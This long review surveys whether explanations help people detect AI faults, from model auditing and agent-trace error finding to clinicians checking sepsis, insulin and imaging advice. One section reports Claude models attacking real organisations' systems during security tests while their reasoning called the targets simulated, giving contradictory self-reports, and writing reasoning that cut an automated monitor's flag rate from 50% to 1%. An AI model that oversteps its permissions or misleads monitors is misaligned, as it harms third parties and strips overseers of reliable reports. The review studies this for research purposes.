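Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an agent to search for natural faults by flagging odd answers and editing the prompt to find their cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program, and 26 of its 30 answers gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

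Behavioural testing alone was enough to find this fault, identify a possible cause and test it, typically for one or two dollars per investigation. The researchers then asked whether tools that describe a model's activations could help predict such results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three such tools, including activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions.

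The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour to be explained, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers did not allow tools that alter activations, because using them could come close to running the experiment itself. The result is therefore not evidence against such interventions.

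Behavioural tests also have weaknesses. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, to look for models that cheat on coding tasks. The measured rate of cheating rose when the researchers gave the auditing model examples of the target model's past behaviour. The rate also rose when they gave the auditor only the abstract of a related test, and the effect disappeared when they described the cheating differently. A developer could therefore mistake a change in the auditor's instructions for a change in the target model.

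### Finding errors in agent traces

When an agent fails after a long run, the developer first has to find the step that went wrong. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this. They collected 148 traces from agents that researched questions on the web or fixed software bugs. Four people with debugging experience marked 841 errors, recording the step where each occurred and assigning it one of more than 20 types. Each trace took them 30 to 40 minutes.

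A model acting as judge reads a whole trace and reports the errors it finds. The strictest score counts a report as correct only if both the step and the type are right:

joint accuracy = (reports with the right step and type) / (all reports)

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the test in 2025. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They work for Deepchecks, which develops AI evaluation tools, and also tested the company's own method, in which GPT-5.4 judges each step separately.

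| Judge | Web research | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, one step at a time | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the researchers left out traces too long for those models to read (23% to 29% of the software traces). All of these models have since been replaced, and the latest ones may do better in a single pass.

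The judges may have recognised errors despite their low scores. Across the whole set, 575 of 1,987 steps contain an error, so picking steps at random would find a faulty one about 29% of the time. On the software traces, GPT-5.4 named a faulty step only 7% of the time, although it identified the types of error much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had. It may often have recognised an error but given the wrong step identifier, which is a long string of letters and digits. Judging one step at a time avoids this problem because the software keeps track of which step the model is reading.

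Even with that method, nearly four in ten reports had the wrong step or error type, and the score does not count errors that the judge missed. Even a correct report leaves most of the developer's work undone. It might show that an agent chose the wrong tool at step 12, but the developer would still need to replay the run with an altered instruction or tool description to find out why.

### What Anthropic's models believed

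In security tests, several Claude models acted on real organisations' systems after the testers told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The logs recorded what the models did, but not whether they knew the systems were real. The right fix depends on this, because a model that was mistaken may need clearer information, while one that knew needs different training.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), suggested that the models had believed their targets were part of the simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly included that claim. In September, Anthropic withdrew the conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. By then, its researchers had questioned paused copies of the models, examined their activations and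 rerun them from edited records.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. But the copies had not seen the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access, so the model's trust in the testers could explain part of the gap.

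The researchers also questioned paused copies of the model, and its stated belief appeared to shift during the run. Soon after it committed to a harmful plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on the real world, but almost none did later. Copies admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told the answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Some answers contradicted each other, so they could not all be honest reports of what the model believed.

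The edited records gave more direct evidence of what influenced each model's actions.

| Model and stated belief | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the systems are simulated | Stronger signs that they are real | It said they might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system is on the public internet | It always gave up its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
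| Internal research model: the internet is a replica | A statement in its own reasoning that the company is real | It stopped in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7: the company is real but part of the exercise | A record showing that the company is years old | It acted in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | It acted in 23% of reruns |

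The written reasoning of Opus 4.7 was a fairly good guide to its behaviour. It wrote that the company was real and that it had permission, but only evidence about permission changed its behaviour much. The reasoning of Mythos 5 was a poor guide, because doubts about being in a simulation could appear there without the model stopping. The internal research model had stopped by itself when it identified a company as real, but reruns showed that it would rarely do so.

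The activations did not settle whether Mythos 5 believed its surroundings were simulated. It described them as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of those, text descriptions of its activations suggested that the surroundings were real. Others described the model as "building a justification for continuing". That could mean the model knew the surroundings were real, or it could refer only to the argument it was writing at the time. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

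The model's reasoning could also hide the fault from an automated monitor. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without the reasoning but only about 1% with it, because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. For the internal research model, however, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning, but it tested a possible fix. Its researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from it, using more tasks that reward appropriate limits, such as stopping when a task is impossible. In simulated tests, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model about 4.1, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The researchers could measure this improvement without knowing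 what Mythos 5 had believed.

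## Clinicians checking treatment advice from a learned policy

Unlike a developer, who can rerun a model many times before deciding whether it is faulty, a doctor in intensive care gets one recommended dose for one patient and has to decide whether to give it. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments on how doctors make this decision, mostly with advice on sepsis. In all of them, the patients were records on a screen or mannequins. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), the plan for a further study, notes that few AI systems that advise clinicians are ever evaluated in practice.

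### Doses with and without an explanation

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour to patients from the AI Clinician's training records. Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four for practice. The doctors saw only the medical data for some patients, and for others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given in similar cases, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the prescriptions.

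| Added information | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI dose had a statistically significant effect with or without the explanation, while the other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation did not clearly change the AI dose's effect. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so they do not seem to have spent much time studying the explanation.

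The measure counts a shift in either direction, so ordinary variation between doctors adds to it. It also cannot show whether the prescriptions improved, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. If the explanation had led doctors to follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, the average shift could have stayed the same.

The explanation was also weak. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the average for their state in the AI Clinician's table. This showed why the patient belonged in that state, but not why the AI Clinician recommended the dose. For the bypass patient, it would not have mentioned the six survivors on whom the advice was based. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons.

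Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Neither these ratings nor attitudes to AI predicted how closely doctors followed the explained doses. Asking doctors whether an explanation helps is therefore a poor way to find out whether it affects what they prescribe.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most doctors had done. Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians then made treatment decisions while thinking aloud. When a SHAP chart showed which measurements had led the model to assign the patient to a particular state, the clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than when they saw the dose alone. They also felt more confident but did not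 follow the advice noticeably more often. All the clinicians saw the dose alone before they saw the chart, so growing familiarity may explain some of the higher ratings.

The recordings showed that clinicians responded to the advice in four ways. Some ignored it throughout, and others relied on at least part of it in every decision. A third group accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The rest "negotiated", for example by giving the recommended fluid but waiting before starting the vasopressor. A study that counts only accepted and rejected advice would miss these differences.

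### Stopping unsafe doses

To test whether doctors catch bad advice, researchers need to know which advice is bad. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore made up the recommendations. The unsafe ones gave far too much or too little of one or both drugs. One patient had infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, and the advice was to increase the vasopressor sharply, which would have raised the pressure further.

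The 38 doctors worked in a simulated intensive-care ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients. For each one, they chose a dose, saw the system's recommendation and could then revise their dose. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, and the first was always safe.

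| Doctor's response | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Did at least one of these | between 36% and 65% | 92% |

(The range for safe advice follows from the two figures above it.)

The doctors would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe doses, and they asked for help with 7 of the other 13. The paper's abstract counts both groups as rejections (92%), which assumes that a senior doctor would have stopped the dose in all 7 cases. But the senior doctors in the experiment let about 17% of unsafe doses through. Requests for help were also common after safe advice, so counting them as successes overstates how well the doctors told safe doses from unsafe ones.

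A third of the advice in this experiment was unsafe, which is probably far more than in a system a hospital would use. If only 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors responded at the same rates, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe doses and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Doctors might also become less watchful if almost all the advice was sound, but the experiment was too short to test this.

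Unsafe advice could also influence the doctors' own prescriptions. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' first choices, so a few doctors making large shifts towards them could account for most of the 0.08 average. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion.

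Junior doctors asked for help much more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor not to stop the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had meant to stop.

### Where the doctors looked

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested whether doctors used explanations to catch unsafe advice. The screen showed four explanations beside each dose: how much better it scored than the alternatives, how changing it would affect predicted mortality, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential past patients. If doctors reject a dangerous dose because they find fault with its reasons, we might expect them to look more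 at the explanations when the dose is dangerous.

Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the 38 doctors. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Fixations on the AI screen rose from an average of 704 with safe advice to 962 with unsafe advice, mostly because doctors looked more at the recommended dose. Fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, from 75 to 94. This increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

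The explanations were also almost useless for catching errors, because the researchers used the same ones for the safe and unsafe versions of each case to avoid varying two things at once. At best, a doctor could notice that the explanation did not fit an extreme dose. Most doctors could probably recognise the unsafe doses without any explanation, since other doctors in a pilot test agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The study shows that doctors can reject extreme doses without paying detectably more attention to the explanations, but it did not test whether a faithful explanation would help them catch a subtler mistake.

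The doctors did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could compare the recommendation with their own plan. A doctor who saw the advice first might find it harder to reject.

Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanation that showed past patients at 1.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Yet they looked at it more than any other explanation, even after adjusting for its size on the screen. It contained more text, which may explain both results. It was also the explanation most likely to have shown doctors that the evidence for the bypass patient's dose was weak, so choosing explanations by their ratings could remove the most useful one.

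Nagendran and colleagues suggest that a fuller experiment would need six groups, one for each combination of advice (safe or unsafe) and explanation (good, poor or none).

### Improving on weak advice

Wrong advice about a complicated patient can be harder to recognize than an extreme dose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested such cases with 228 American critical-care physicians, 78% of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis.

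Their system finds 100 similar cases in past records, calculates what share of those patients died in hospital after each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. It does not use reinforcement learning. Some of these rates can depend on only a few patients, as the bypass patient's dose did. Across 6,928 past patients, the system's advice had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. For patients with many abnormal measurements or widely differing treatment options, its estimated value was lower than the doctors', though the difference could have been due to chance.

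The researchers chose six complicated patients and wrote a detailed account of each. Five experienced specialists, who did not see the AI advice, rated 14 to 16 possible treatments per patient. Each physician in the experiment then chose treatments for four to six of the patients, one of them without advice. The advice was either a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A decision counted as optimal if it had the specialists' top rating for that patient.

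| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation reached 56.3%, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Physicians without advice also did better than the system, by about 15 percentage points, which accounts for most of the 24.5-point gap. The other 9 points could be due to chance, because no form of advice was significantly better than none.

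The clear difference was between showing a single recommendation and showing options to avoid. Even this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) in the preregistered analysis, which used the full ratings instead of counting optimal choices. The researchers had expected less direct advice to encourage independent thought, but some physicians found it frustrating to see opposing options with similar scores. When the system wrongly listed a good treatment as one to avoid, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

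Sivaraman and colleagues think the single recommendation helped because physicians adapted it. One patient, a 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection, had very low blood pressure after a litre of fluid. The share of physicians who chose to start a vasopressor only if she did not respond to fluid was 24 percentage points higher with the recommendation. The system could not have recommended this, because none of its plans depended on the patient's response. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose treatments close to it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, though this increase was not statistically significant. These nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away.

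The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it depends on only six patients. Moving partway towards poor advice works well if the best treatment happens to be close to it, but another set of patients might give a different result. Physicians copied the recommendation exactly 26.8% of the time, whereas 8.0% chose the same plan unaided. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

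### The doctor's own judgement

Physicians saw only one reason for the single recommendation, a note that it came from the outcomes of 100 similar patients. They still overrode much of the poor advice, as the doctors in the London ward did with extreme doses. In both experiments, doctors seem to have caught errors mainly by comparing the advice with their own assessment of the patient.

This defence is strongest when the advice is far from what a competent doctor would do. Many doctors would probably have rejected the bypass patient's dose without knowing about the six survivors. An explanation could add more when the doctor is unsure or about to make the same mistake as the system. Such cases may be common, because the American physicians missed the optimal treatment more than half the time without advice.

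In written comments, 23 clinicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice, and 10 wanted to know which clinical features the system used. Seven said the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One physician felt that "someone else was watching over me". A recommendation can therefore make clinicians think harder even without an explanation, although seven comments are weak evidence of how often this happens.

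### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, tested what happens when a recommended insulin dose stays the same but its explanation is wrong. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 hospital patients, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and then with the dose and up to ten reasons for it. The researchers measured error as the average difference from doses chosen by three specialists.

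| Help given | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose with explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The dose and explanation together significantly reduced errors compared with no help, but mainly among the four junior clinicians. The further improvement from adding the explanation to the dose was not significant. All the clinicians went through the conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, and saw the same patients each time, so practice may have contributed. The senior clinicians also became more confident, though their accuracy hardly changed.

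For ten of the patients, the researchers then secretly replaced the real reasons with false ones by shuffling the inputs and their supposed effects. Experts checked that none of the new reasons was medically plausible. The recommended doses did not change. The system helped clinicians less and in some cases hindered them, especially junior clinicians.

The content of the explanations therefore mattered. Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier study of people outside medicine in which an explanation made advice more influential whether its quality was good or poor. The score that He and colleagues used to measure benefit, however, combined accuracy and confidence. A clinician who noticed that the reasons were nonsense might sensibly have become less confident in the dose, and this would have counted as harm. A clinician who then moved away from a good dose would also have become less accurate.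 The result may show that the false reasons misled clinicians, that clinicians detected them, or both.

It does not show that good explanations help clinicians catch bad doses. Testing that would require the opposite experiment, with a wrong dose and an explanation that faithfully shows why the system chose it.

The real explanations have another problem. The researchers fitted them to the network's outputs, as SHAP does, but added a penalty for reasons that contradicted medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original method's explanation, this combination had pushed the next dose down. The researchers considered that wrong, and in the explanation produced with the penalty, it had pushed the dose up.

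The share of reasons that specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But this measures plausibility, and the network may actually have lowered the dose for the reason first given. If so, the original explanation revealed a fault that the revised one hid. A penalty of this kind cannot make the explanation fit the network's sampled outputs more closely, and it will usually make the fit worse. Clinicians who rely on such explanations to detect bad reasoning could be less likely to see it.

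### What makes doctors reconsider

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) first studied how doctors choose treatments without an AI tool, by following six critical-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan, which the group discussed and a senior clinician approved. Several people therefore had a chance to notice a mistake, unlike in the experiments where a single doctor used a screen.

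The clinicians mostly followed guidelines when they first suspected sepsis. They differed more over later decisions, such as how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatment from a recovering patient. AI advice seemed most useful to them for these later decisions, but the cases were often complicated and the evidence limited. One clinician wanted a tool that would interrupt habitual thinking and prompt the team to pause.

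In a second study, 25 doctors in specialist training thought aloud while treating four complicated sepsis patients, with an AI display for three of the patients. The displays came from the same model as the advice in the experiment with 228 physicians. One display listed the features that the patient shared most closely with similar past cases and the features that were most unusual. The researchers saw no sign that the shared features influenced anyone's reasoning.

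For one patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease as an unusual feature, although a recent scan had found no current problem. The flag seemed at first to be a reason not to give fluid, but it prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to look for further evidence, and they decided that the heart could cope with more fluid. None of the six doctors who treated this patient without AI gave more than a litre. It is unknown whether the extra fluid would have helped.

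This may explain part of the 2023 result, because the explanation that had no clear effect on the 86 doctors also listed what was typical about the patient. A list of differences shows the doctor where past cases may be a poor guide. For the bypass patient, it could have included her recent surgery or the fluid on her lungs, but only if they were in the system's data.

In four cases, a doctor also reconsidered a treatment after seeing that few others had used it. A similar display would have shown how rarely doctors had given the dose recommended for the bypass patient. But such a display could discourage a doctor from using an unusual treatment that was better, and finding such treatments is one reason to build a learned policy.

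When clinicians on the rounds were uncertain, they often gave a small amount of fluid and watched what happened. One of them said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". Clinicians can check a recommendation this way without an explanation, provided they have time and the dose is small enough to be safe if the advice is wrong. The experiments ended each case after a single decision, so the doctors never saw how the patient responded.

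## Clinicians checking diagnostic advice

Nobody knew the best dose for most patients in the sepsis experiments, so researchers could rarely tell whether an explanation had improved a decision. Diagnoses are easier to score because researchers can choose cases with known answers. Most evidence on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors therefore concerns single diagnoses, often made from one image.

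Some of this evidence applies to agents that act in sequence. A pharmacist approving an agent's order for amoxicillin has much the same task as a radiologist reviewing a suggested diagnosis, since both must decide whether to accept an answer that is usually right. But whether a dose is appropriate can depend on what the agent does next, and a supervisor may have to review dozens of its steps. The diagnostic studies tested neither complication, so their participants probably had an easier task than people supervising agents would.

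### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Automation bias can be strong even among specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

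| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, warns against applying these figures to ordinary screening. The AI system was fictitious, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make. The radiologists also never rated the images without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the suggestions may not have caused some of their mistakes.

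The doctors in the London sepsis experiment did much better, probably because they had already chosen a dose themselves and the unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a wrong BI-RADS rating can look quite reasonable.

Clinicians can also be less alert when a system flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and, by design, included many AI errors. If the effect is real, a pharmacist might check an agent's order less carefully when the screen shows no warning.

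Training may not prevent wrong advice from misleading clinicians. In one trial, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about as much harm when researchers attributed it to a human expert rather than an AI, which suggests that part of automation bias is ordinary deference to advice.

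Clinicians can still do better overall with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms raised the number of breast cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

An explanation should be most useful when it exposes a fault in the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing to fail. They assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from deliberately biased models. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps (saliency maps laid over the chest X-ray).

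The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
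| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

(Clinicians without AI were 73.0% accurate.)

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered only about 2 points of the lost accuracy, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

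These heatmaps seem to have been faithful, since they highlighted the feature the model used. But a faithful explanation can fail when the reader doesn't recognise the model's fault in it. A clinician can't tell from a patch of colour over a collarbone that the model is estimating the patient's age. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar obstacle in a study of dog photographs, where people rejected a faulty classifier only if they knew about misleading cues and had scores for named concepts.

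### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Text can state a reason that readers would have to guess from a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in different formats.

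| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

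(Where the last column has two figures, the first is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the second for those with a wrong explanation. For the lists, it counts only the first diagnosis.)

Only the group shown step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without AI. It also did significantly better than the group shown only a diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and the group shown lists, by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow or overrule the model.

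Part of the advantage may have come from better advice. The step-by-step diagnoses were right in 16 of the 20 cases and the bare ones in 15. Radiologists followed right diagnoses about 90% of the time and wrong ones about 30% of the time, so they were correct in at most 70% of the cases where the diagnosis was wrong. One more right diagnosis in 20 could therefore account for roughly 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference in average accuracy.

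The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group still did better. But step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. This second analysis has less data, so it could miss a real effect, and the researchers note that it leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. In those cases, though, it is hard to tell whether radiologists benefited from the reasoning or just from a better answer.

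The radiologists' response to wrong advice is harder to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. Those who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, but they should have followed them less often if the reasoning had helped them detect errors. The difference was larger for correct diagnoses, which radiologists followed 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% without it. The reasoning may have mainly made correct answers more convincing, which helps when a model is usually right but does not protect patients when it is wrong.

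Step-by-step reasoning led to far fewer errors than lists of five possible diagnoses. When the first suggestion on a list was wrong, radiologists followed it most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can look complete, so physicians stop looking for other possibilities. The difference in errors may therefore have arisen because the lists made checking worse, not because the reasoning made it better.

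The model alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists would have scored higher by copying its step-by-step diagnoses. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They recorded their own diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model and answered again, then read the model's reasoning and gave a final answer. Their scores rose significantly after they saw the suggestions, mainly among physicians who did not specialise in blood diseases, but reading the reasoning brought no further significant gain.

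When the right diagnosis was missing from the suggestions, physicians rarely improved, even after they saw the reasoning. This is partly due to how improvement was measured, since they could improve only by naming a disease the model had left out. The physicians had also answered twice before they saw the reasoning, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Neither this study nor the one with radiologists tested whether the written reasoning was faithful.

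### Safety tests in medical imaging

Explanations usually appeal to clinicians more than they improve clinicians' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 22 studies that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful in practice, 20 had positive results. Only six of the 51 tested safety directly, for instance by including wrong predictions to see whether clinicians would accept them.

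| Explanation | Clinicians | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against a diagnosis | 10 | Benefit |
| Similar past cases | 16 | Benefit |
| Several formats, including SHAP | 10 | Harm |
| Increasing amounts of detail about breast images | 28 | Harm |
| Coloured saliency maps | 16 | None |
| Concept scores and typical examples | 6 | Mixed |

The evidence for harm varies in strength. In the study with several explanation formats, clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time, even though the researchers had planted errors in it. The explanations therefore did not prevent automation bias, but this result does not show that they caused it. The breast-imaging study gives better evidence of harm, because diagnostic accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Each study included so few clinicians that the even split between benefit and harm is weak evidence of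 how often explanations are safe.

Larger studies also found little benefit from heatmaps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons identified tumours more accurately with AI predictions (87.7%) than without them (82.5%), but adding saliency maps raised accuracy only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. About 31% of the decisions they changed after seeing the maps were changes for the worse. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information. When an emergency department used AI with heatmaps on real patients, its 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

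### Explanations that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this record is mixed because an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the system draws the path, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

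The path is useful even if the system did not find it that way. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to someone making a single decision, although it may matter to a developer looking for faults. A list of influential inputs may describe the computation accurately, but a doctor who learns that lactate counted most still cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right.

Fok and Weld examined 29 results from earlier studies to see whether people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the combination did better. In the other 24, it did better only three times, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score had worked without an explanation. However, none of the five successes involved medicine. Fok and Weld also decided which explanations allowed checking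 after the results were public, so their sorting may have favoured their theory.

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of checking matters. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A doctor rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, then diagnoses each rejected case alone and is right in a share h of them. The combined accuracy is

a(1 − f) + [af + (1 − a)d] × h

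Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor 75%. If the doctor rejects 90% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, their combined accuracy is 92.5%. If the doctor cannot tell them apart and rejects 30% of both, combined accuracy is 78.5%, which is worse than the AI alone. The difference comes entirely from the doctor's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether language models' written justifications give readers this ability. They divided answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the justification. Their score is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups once readers see the justification, so a reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5. Averaging across the groups prevents justifications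 from scoring well just because the model is usually right.

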